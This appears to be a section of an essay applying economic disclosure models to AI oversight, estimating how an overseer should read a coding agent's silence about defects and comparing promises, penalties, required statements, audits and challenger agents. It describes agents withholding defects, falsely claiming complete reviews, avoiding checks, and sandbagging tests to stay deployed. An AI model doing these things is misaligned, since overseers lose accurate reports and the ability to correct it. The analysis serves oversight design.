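Suppose 20% of modules like the refund code have a serious defect. When a module has one, the agent comes across the evidence 60% of the time, can report it in 80% of those cases, and withholds 10% of what it can report. Assume for now that it never reports a defect in sound code. The numbers are invented, but each stage corresponds to a test described earlier: the log of what the agent opened, the questions put to copies of it, and the trials that vary how much the agent loses by disclosing.

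Out of 10,000 modules, 2,000 are defective, and the agent's reports divide them as follows:

| What happens to the defect | Modules | Share of silent defective cases |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never meets the evidence | 800 | 70% |
| It meets the evidence but can't report it | 240 | 21% |
| It could report the defect but withholds it | 96 | 8.5% |
| It reports the defect | 864 | – |

The agent is also silent about all 8,000 sound modules, so after a clean report the probability of a defect is 1,136 / (1,136 + 8,000), or 12.4%. Silence is mildly good news here, unlike in Dye's model, because this agent can't prove that code is sound and usually reports a defect it could have hidden.

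Improving different stages has very different effects:

| Change to the agent | Chance of a defect after silence |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| It meets the evidence 95% of the time | 7.3% |
| It can report everything it meets | 10.3% |
| It never withholds | 11.5% |
| It withholds half of what it can report | 16.0% |
| It withholds everything | 20.0% |

With these numbers, an overseer would gain less than one percentage point by removing all withholding and five by getting the agent to look in the right places. When the agent never saw most of the missed defects, suspicion about its motives is a poor guide to where the effort should go.

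Withholding matters more once the agent is good at finding evidence. If it finds 95% of the evidence, then among the silent defective cases it never noticed the defect in 16%, can't report it in 60% and withholds it in 24%. The chance of a defect after silence then ranges from 5.7% with no withholding to 20% with complete withholding, compared with 11.5% to 20% for the original agent. An overseer who upgrades to a more capable agent can therefore learn more from its silence, but only if the agent is willing to report what it finds.

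To update on silence, the overseer doesn't need the three component rates separately, only their product, the overall reporting rate. Here that is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 43%, and a planted-evidence test can measure it directly if the agent has to find the evidence itself. If the agent reported 43 of 100 planted defects, the confidence interval for the reporting rate would be 34% to 53%, and the chance of a defect after silence would range from 14.2% down to 10.6%. The assumed 20% defect rate matters more. If only 10% of modules were defective, the chance after silence would be 5.9%, and if 40% were, it would be 27.5%. If the agent wrongly reported a defect in 5% of sound modules, the chance after silence would rise only from 12.4% to 13.0%.

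Smyth and colleagues measured rates that can be used in a similar calculation. The table uses the share of planted defects that agents missed and again assumes a 20% prior and no false alarms.

| Type of review | Planted defects missed | Chance of a given defect if the report doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% | 7.5% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 42.0% | 9.5% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 58.2% | 12.7% |
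| Admitted the gap | 76.8% | 16.1% |

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, partly because many of their reports came from a review of mathematical proofs, where the defects were harder to spot. After such a report, an overseer has reason to worry more about the code but not to trust the agent less, because its warning was accurate. Without a log, the first three types are hard to tell apart. Together they missed 45% of the defects, so a given defect that the report doesn't mention still has a 10% chance of being present.

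### How people misread silence

Few people do such calculations when they read a report, and experiments suggest their first impressions are too generous. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had 324 people play almost exactly the five-level game that introduced unraveling. Each session had 45 rounds, and receivers guessed the sender's number, from 1 to 5, instead of giving a rating.

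Senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s more than 80% of the time, but 2s only 44.5% of the time and 1s 11% of the time. These rates imply that the silent senders' numbers averaged less than 1.9. Receivers who got no feedback guessed too high, at about 2.24 if they kept the same role throughout and 2.28 if they switched roles. A receiver who trusted the theory and always guessed 1 would often have guessed too low, since many silent senders had a 2 or more. In a version with ten numbers, Jin and colleagues found that receivers guessed 3.42 on average when the silent senders' numbers averaged 2.62.

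Receivers made this mistake partly because they misjudged senders. In the sessions without feedback where players switched roles, they thought that senders with a 2 reported it 28% of the time, but the real figure was 43%. Silence looks less bad if middling senders often stay silent, so receivers who underestimate how often those senders report will guess too high. These players had been senders themselves, and senders' beliefs about receivers' guesses were accurate on average. Multiplying the payoffs by ten didn't noticeably improve receivers' guesses.

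When players learned the true number after every round, the average guess after silence fell to 1.90, and by the last 15 rounds receivers hardly overestimated. Receivers who learned that they had guessed too high lowered their next guess after a silence. Giving players only the overall reporting rates reduced overestimates much more slowly.

An overseer usually gets slow feedback, if any. Nobody investigates most clean reports, and a refund error may come to light months later, when no one remembers what the report said. Planted evidence can supply the missing feedback, because the overseer learns right after reading the report what the agent left out. But the experiment's lesson only partly applies to overseers. Every sender in the experiment had the evidence, so receivers had no innocent explanation for silence, while in the worked example most silence about defects was innocent.

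People also misread reports that disclose a lot. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compares *concealment*, in which the sender shows less evidence than it could, with *selection*, in which the sender shows as much as it can but picks the best. In the experiment, the sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow and saw some balls drawn from it, each labeled A, B, C or D. Red urns had 45% A balls and yellow ones 10%. The sender could show the receiver up to one ball in some sessions and up to three in others, and earned more when the receiver thought a red urn was more likely. The 414 participants each played 30 rounds. Senders saw 10 balls, 50 balls, or only as many as they could show.

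When senders had no spare balls to choose from, they disclosed only 66% of what they could in the one-ball sessions and 63% in the three-ball sessions. With 10 or 50 balls, they disclosed 95% to 100%, so there was almost no silence to interpret. Instead of staying silent, they picked balls that favored red.

The same ball is much weaker evidence when the sender has picked it. Suppose a sender always shows its best ball, and that ball is an A. If the sender drew one ball, the chance that the urn is red is 0.45/0.55, or 82%. If it drew 10, the chance is 60%, because a yellow urn will produce at least one A about two thirds of the time. If it drew 50, the chance is barely above 50%, and the receiver has learned almost nothing. But the absence of good evidence is more revealing when the sender has drawn more balls. If the best of 10 balls is a B or worse, the chance that the urn is red is below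 1%.

Receivers became more skeptical as senders had more balls to choose from, but not skeptical enough. Their mistakes about concealed and selected evidence were similar in size, but selection misled them more overall because it was much more common. When the urn was yellow, a minority of senders consistently withheld their best balls, which would have been misleading. This made the reports more informative than the theory predicts.

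A coding agent's report will often look like the 50-ball case, with a few passing tests chosen from many. Suppose the agent attaches three comparisons of old and new refunds, all of which match. The three matches are fairly good evidence that the code is sound if the agent ran only those three, but very weak evidence if it ran 50 and picked the best three. The receivers in the experiment were too optimistic even though they knew how many balls the sender had seen, whereas an overseer without a log doesn't know how many comparisons the agent ran.

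## Changing the rules so that silence tells more

When an overseer can't tell whether an agent ran three comparisons or fifty, changing the reporting rules may work better than continuing to reinterpret the reports. A new rule can affect how much the agent withholds, how much it omits by accident, and its incentive to look for evidence at all. Sometimes a rule improves one of these and makes another worse.

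### Promising rewards in advance

One option is to announce the reward for each kind of report and then keep to it. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016), in *Evidence Games*, work out how much such a promise helps. In their main example, a dean wants to pay a professor what he or she is worth, while the professor wants as much as possible. Half of professors have no evidence about their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad evidence, such as a rejection, and are worth 30. Professors can show or hide evidence, but those without any can't prove that they have none.

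If the dean decides after hearing from the professor, this is Dye's model with a few numbers in it. Professors with good evidence show it and earn 90. Those with bad evidence keep quiet, so the dean pays a silent professor

(0.50 × 60 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75 = 50

The dean could instead commit beforehand to a salary for each possible report. Professors with a rejection will reveal it only if that pays at least as much as silence. But they are worth less than professors with no evidence, so paying them more than silent professors would move at least one of the two salaries further from what that group is worth. The dean therefore does best to pay both groups the same, and the best single salary is 50, which silent professors were already getting.

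A promise to interpret silence favorably makes decisions less accurate. If the dean pays silent professors 60, as though none of them were hiding anything, the average squared error of the salaries rises from 150 to 225. Hart and colleagues apply this reasoning to the American rule that a judge or jury may not hold a defendant's silence against them, and conclude that courts should let judges and juries do so. They consider only how well verdicts fit the facts, and a right to silence may have other purposes.

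Hart and colleagues prove that the result holds for any number of pieces of evidence under three conditions. Every sender must want the highest reward it can get, whatever its evidence shows. It must be able to reveal all its evidence, and it must reveal all of it when doing so earns the same reward as revealing only part.

A trained model may not meet these conditions. Suppose professors with a rejection want a salary close to 50, because a higher one brings duties they dislike. The dean can promise 30 for a rejection and 75 for silence. These professors prefer 30 to 75, so they reveal the rejection, and the promise separates the two groups. An AI system might also prefer a middling score, like the models that had a reason to score below 50% on a test so that they would still be deployed. The proof also assumes that senders know what evidence they have, and no promise can get an agent to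 disclose a refund error it hasn't recognized.

People don't fully behave as the theory predicts either. Osun and Ozbay, in *Evidence Games*, a separate paper with the same main title, ran a simple version of the game as an experiment and found that commitment did help, which they attribute to an aversion to lying. For example, suppose hiding a rejection bothers a professor as much as losing 10 in salary. Without a promise, the professor still hides it, since silence pays 50 or more and the truth pays 30. If the dean promises 43 for a rejection and 53 for silence, the professor no longer gains by hiding it, and the average squared error falls from 150 to about 67. An agent with even a weak trained preference for honesty might respond to a promise in the same way.

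A more important difference between the dean and an overseer is that the dean decides only the salary, while an overseer can also act on what it learns. If the dean promises 50 for a rejection and 50 for silence, professors have no reason to hide rejections, but the dean has agreed not to use what they reveal. An engineer who learns about the refund error can repair the code and still give the agent the grade it would have received for staying silent. Promising that grade is useful even though it doesn't make the grades more accurate.

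OpenAI's confessions follow this approach, since a confession can't lower the reward for the main answer. But graders have to keep the promise not to penalize admissions. They will be tempted to mark work down once they have seen a defect, and if they do, an agent trained on their grades will learn that admitting defects lowers its grades. The promise also doesn't prevent evidence from being left out of the report by accident.

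### Penalizing omissions

A seemingly more direct approach is to punish agents for what they leave out. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye 2015, a draft of a paper published in 2017) adds damages to Dye's 1985 model. If an investigator finds that a seller withheld information, the seller pays the buyer some multiple of the amount the buyer overpaid. Over a wide range, higher damages lead sellers to disclose less.

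Dye admits that this looks wrong at first. Damages insure the buyer against hidden faults, so the buyer will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing, and the higher price makes silence attractive to more sellers. The prospect of paying damages doesn't offset this, because the damages are proportional to the overpayment. A seller who gains 0.2 by hiding bad news and expects to return half of it still keeps 0.1.

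Dye uses a normal distribution, but the same reasoning works when quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. With a 25% chance that the seller has no evidence, the results are:

| Expected damages, as a share of the overpayment | Price after silence, and threshold | Informed sellers who withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.333 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.387 | 39% |
| 80% | 0.442 | 44% |

When damages exceed 100%, sellers no longer gain from hiding bad news. In Dye's model, higher damages also encourage sellers who can improve the asset before the sale to invest more in it, because a better asset is less likely to leave them with bad news to hide.

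The insurance effect arises because the buyer receives the money. A lower training score compensates nobody, so when graders penalize omissions, an overseer has no reason to rate silence more generously. If a vendor promised to pay for any defect its agent had concealed, however, customers might inspect clean reports less carefully.

Without compensation, a proportional penalty smaller than the gain from hiding leaves the threshold at 0.333. A fixed penalty deters some withholding. If a sender who withholds expects to lose 0.1, whatever the evidence shows, the threshold falls to 0.24. Stopping all withholding would take an expected penalty of 0.5, because the senders with the worst evidence gain most from hiding it.

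Penalties can increase disclosure in later models too. *Damages and Materiality* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) describes a model by Schantl and Wagenhofer in which a manager caught withholding news also suffers a fixed loss of reputation. Managers then disclose some very bad news to protect themselves but still withhold mildly bad news. Overall disclosure rises only if this deterrent outweighs the insurance effect.

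Gietzmann and Ostaszewski's model runs in continuous time between two mandatory reports, and the manager receives private news at random times. The manager can be "sparing", disclosing only news above a threshold, or "candid", disclosing everything. Higher damages raise the sparing manager's threshold, as in Dye's model, but they can also make the manager switch to candor. The switch comes earlier if the law also requires a larger loss before investors can claim.

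They also criticize earlier models for assuming that a court eventually learns what the manager knew. In their model, damages depend on how far the firm's reported value falls below what the market expected after the silence, so no one has to prove that the manager had the information. This rule would be risky for training an AI agent, because a bad surprise doesn't show that the agent knew anything.

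In the earlier example of 10,000 modules, the agent couldn't have reported 1,040 of the 1,136 unreported defects. If graders penalized it for every unreported defect that later came to light, about 92% of the penalties would be for those 1,040.

The agent could learn to warn about every module. Among the modules on which it has nothing to report, 8,000 are sound and 1,040 are defective. If its penalty for a missed defect is more than about 7.7 times its penalty for a false alarm, it does better to call them all suspicious. The overseer would then have no silence to interpret, but the warnings would be useless. Penalties also apply only to omissions that someone discovers, so they favor agents whose omissions are hard to discover.

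Graders could avoid most of this by applying the penalty only when a log shows that the agent had the evidence and when copies of the agent can report it if asked. They would still penalize an agent that forgot a result, but that may teach it to keep better notes. An agent could also escape the penalty by never acquiring the evidence.

### Requiring a statement in place of silence

An overseer can forbid silence by requiring the agent to complete a line for each important part of the code. For refunds, for example, the agent would have to write "I checked refunds and found nothing", "I checked refunds and found this", or "I did not check refunds".

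*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) points out that a direct question can turn voluntary disclosure into mandatory disclosure. Suppose the law lets a seller keep quiet about bad news, and the buyer asks, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" If the seller must answer truthfully, the buyer will learn of any bad news. The right to stay silent therefore survives only if the law also lets the seller lie in reply. An overseer has no reason to let an agent lie, and can ask the question every time.

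A required statement also reduces accidental omissions, because the agent can use the form to check for what it might have left out. If a form cut the random losses in the earlier example from 24% to 5%, the threshold would fall from 0.33 to 0.20, so strategic senders would disclose more as well.

The statement also separates two kinds of clean report. Suppose that in the 10,000-module example, the agent meets the evidence exactly when it checks the relevant files, which it does 60% of the time. After an ordinary clean report, the chance of a defect was 12.4%. With truthful statements about checking, it becomes 20% for the modules the agent didn't check and 6.5% for those where it checked and reported nothing. (The 6.5% includes defects that it couldn't report and a few that it withheld.)

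But agents sometimes give false assurances, and a form that asks for an assurance may produce more false ones. The middle row of this table uses a rate from the tests by Smyth and colleagues, which is how often agents with an incomplete review claimed it was complete.

| Unchecked modules that the agent says it checked | Chance of a defect after "I checked and found nothing" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.5% |
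| 52.8% | 10.5% |
| 100% | 12.4% |

In the last row, the statement gives the overseer no more information than silence did. It may do harm, because an overseer who takes it at face value will estimate the chance of a defect at about half its real level.

A false statement is easier to catch than an omission. An overseer can compare "I checked refunds" with a protected log without knowing anything about refunds, and penalizing false claims never punishes an agent that was merely ignorant. The overseer needn't check every claim. If a false claim is worth 0.1 to the agent and the overseer audits one claim in ten, a penalty above 1 makes the expected penalty for lying larger than the gain.

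A log can't show whether the agent understood a result, so the overseer should also ask the agent to attach the comparison itself for someone else to read.

It makes sense to combine audits with required statements. With audits alone, a strategic agent may lie less but stay silent more often, as Grok did under automatic checking in the games described earlier. Requiring statements without audits may lead it to lie where it would otherwise have stayed silent.

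### When an agent would rather not know

"I did not check refunds" is a useful admission. But if an agent that didn't check gets an average rating, while one that did must report whatever it found, the agent may prefer not to check.

Suppose a professor has no evidence yet but can get some, and it is equally likely to be good (90) or bad (30).

| Rule | Expected salary after looking | Salary without looking | Gain from looking |
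|---|---|---|---|
| The professor may hide bad evidence, and silence pays 50 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| The professor must show any evidence found | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Under the second rule, even a small cost is enough to stop the professor from looking.

Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find this trade-off among companies that can test their products for dangers. If disclosure is mandatory and companies comply, silence can only mean that the company didn't test, so consumers don't think worse of the product. But companies also test less, because they can't hide a bad result. Either rule may be better for society, since companies collect more information under voluntary disclosure but publish only the good part of it.

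Earlier work was more favorable to a duty to disclose. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on acquiring information, and that sellers should have to disclose. Buyers, however, may not look for valuable information at all unless they are free to keep quiet about it. Polinsky and Shavell explain that sellers in that model capture the whole benefit of a sale, so they have the right incentive to investigate even when they must report what they find.

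Bar-Gill and Porat show what changes when the seller already has a suspicion. A homeowner thinks there may be water under the house, which could damage the foundations, and can hire a surveyor to find out. If the homeowner must disclose the surveyor's report, owners who expect good news hire surveyors to set themselves apart. Owners who expect bad news don't, so that buyers will think their houses are better. When the purpose of a survey is to find and repair damage, the owners who most need one are therefore the least likely to get it. An agent that half suspects a rounding problem could have the same reason not to check refunds.

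The overseer may not be able to solve this by watching whether the agent looks. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) model a sender who chooses how much evidence to gather and then whether to pay to have it certified. They find that when the receiver can see the evidence-gathering, the sender gathers nothing useful. The receiver is never better off than when the gathering is hidden, and is sometimes worse off.

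If the dean can see that a professor hasn't looked for evidence, the professor can't be hiding any, so the dean pays 60. Looking costs something and can't raise the average salary above 60, so the professor has no reason to look. Suppose instead that the dean can't see whether professors look and believes that none do. A professor can then look in secret, show good evidence to earn 90, and hide bad evidence to earn the same 60 as anyone who stays silent. The average salary from looking is 75, so looking is worthwhile if it costs less than 15, and in that case the dean sometimes receives evidence.

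Whitmeyer and Zhang also find that free certification can be bad for the receiver. If gathering evidence costs something and certifying it costs nothing, the sender learns nothing and has its ignorance certified. If a log can prove "I did not check," an agent can likewise skip the check and show the log. When evidence is even slightly costly, the sender gathers only enough to learn whether the news is worth certifying. An agent might similarly run a test that returns "pass" or "fail" and never look at how many refunds were wrong. Whitmeyer and Zhang argue that their main findings carry over to Dye's model.

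Keeping logs helps an overseer when the check is compulsory, but may backfire when it is optional. The receiver in the model can't commit to anything, so it has to give a fair rating to anyone who visibly hasn't looked, whereas an overseer can refuse code that arrives without a refund comparison. Similarly, if the dean promises to pay only 50 to anyone who visibly hasn't looked, looking is worth up to 10. Once the dean knows that the professor has evidence, silence counts against the professor again, so the professor discloses the evidence.

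Rewarding an agent for looking, whatever it finds, also helps. An overseer can give credit for running the comparison whether or not the refunds match. Bar-Gill and Porat propose a related rule for sales, in which the seller must disclose bad news, but only after the parties sign the contract. Sellers then investigate more than under ordinary mandatory disclosure, and the buyer still learns about the water in time to treat it. An agent that receives its grade before making a full report would be in a position similar to the seller's.

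Agents that leave files unopened may stop early because training rewarded finishing, or because nothing in the task pointed to those files. Many of them probably aren't avoiding bad news. A compulsory check works whatever the reason, so the overseer doesn't need to know it.

### Adding an opponent

The option to stay silent can also change what an agent chooses to do. In *Disclosure and Choice*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018) study an agent that picks a project and may later receive proof of how it turned out, which it can show or hide. The observer doesn't see which project the agent picked.

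In their example, a safe project always yields 4, and a risky one yields 0 or 6 with equal chances, so the safe project is better on average. Suppose the agent wants only a high rating and has a 40% chance of getting proof of the result. An observer who expects the safe project gives a silent agent a rating of 4. If the agent secretly picks the risky project, it can show a 6 and hide a 0, so its rating averages 5 when it has proof and is 4 when it doesn't. Its overall average is 4.4, higher than the 4 it would get from the safe project, so it picks the risky one.

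The observer can work this out and stops expecting the safe project. Silence then earns a rating of only 2.25, because the agent may be hiding a 0, and the agent's average rating is 3. The agent would have been better off if it could have committed to the safe project, but switching back now would give it an average of only 2.95, since it often can't prove that it got a 4.

When outcomes can't be negative, the agent loses at most half of what the best project would have earned it. If a quarter of its payoff depends on the real outcome and the rest on the rating, it loses at most a quarter. Ben-Porath and colleagues also find that agents favor projects that produce proof more often. A coding agent might therefore choose a change that existing tests can confirm over a better one that they can't.

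As a remedy, Ben-Porath and colleagues study adding a *challenger*, a second party that wants the observer to think badly of the project and can also show or hide proof. In the example, the challenger has the same 40% chance of getting proof as the agent. If the observer expects the safe project and the agent secretly picks the risky one, the agent will show a 6 when it can, but the challenger will show a 0 when it can. The risky project now averages 3.6, less than the safe project's 4, so the agent sticks with the safe one. The researchers prove that choices are efficient whenever the two sides are equally likely to have proof.

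A challenger also makes silence rarer. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the agent has a 25% chance of having no evidence. Half of agents then stay silent, and their average quality is 0.333. If a challenger has the same chance of having no evidence, one side or the other proves the quality 75% of the time. When both stay silent, the average quality is 0.5, the same as for all agents, so silence no longer counts against the agent, but the overseer has to rely on it only half as often.

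If the challenger is better informed than the agent, the agent becomes too cautious. Suppose the agent chooses between a safe project worth 10 and a risky one worth either 0 or 100, and the challenger always has proof of the project's value while the agent never does. If the observer expects the safe project, the challenger will reveal the risky project's value if it is 0 and stay silent if it is 100. The agent therefore can't gain from choosing the risky project, even though it is worth 50 on average.

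For the payment code, the challenger could be a second AI agent that earns its reward by proving defects. Proving a defect is usually easier than proving there are none. The first agent might respond by keeping the old refund code inside a wrapper when a clean rewrite would be better. The overseer should require a failing test or other hard evidence, or the challenger will have a reason to raise false alarms.

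A challenger helps more with defects when it doesn't miss the same ones as the first agent. If it independently finds 80% of the defects that the first agent didn't report, the chance of a defect falls from 12.4% after one clean report to 2.8% after two. If it is a copy of the first agent and opens the same files, it may report only the defects that the first agent withheld, and the chance falls only to 11.5%. A challenger built on a different model and instructed to start from different files would probably be worth the extra cost.

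### Choosing a measure

An overseer will often have to combine these measures, because the same agent can be silent for different reasons in different runs.

| Why the agent is silent | What helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It never looked | Make the check compulsory and log it | An average rating for "not checked" gives it no reason to look |
| It suspected a defect and avoided looking | Give credit for running the check, whatever the result | It may run the weakest test that counts |
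| It had the evidence but couldn't recognize or report it | Have a different agent examine the code separately | Penalties teach it to warn about everything |
| Results went missing at random | Require a statement on each item | It may claim checks that it never ran, so audit against the log |
| A tool lost bad results more often than good ones | Repair the tool and keep its full output | Promises and penalties for the agent leave the fault in place |
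| It withheld a bad result | Promise that admissions won't lower its grade, and penalize only omissions of evidence it could report | Graders may break the promise |
| It chose work whose failures it could hide | Add a challenger with equal access to evidence | A better-informed challenger makes it too cautious |
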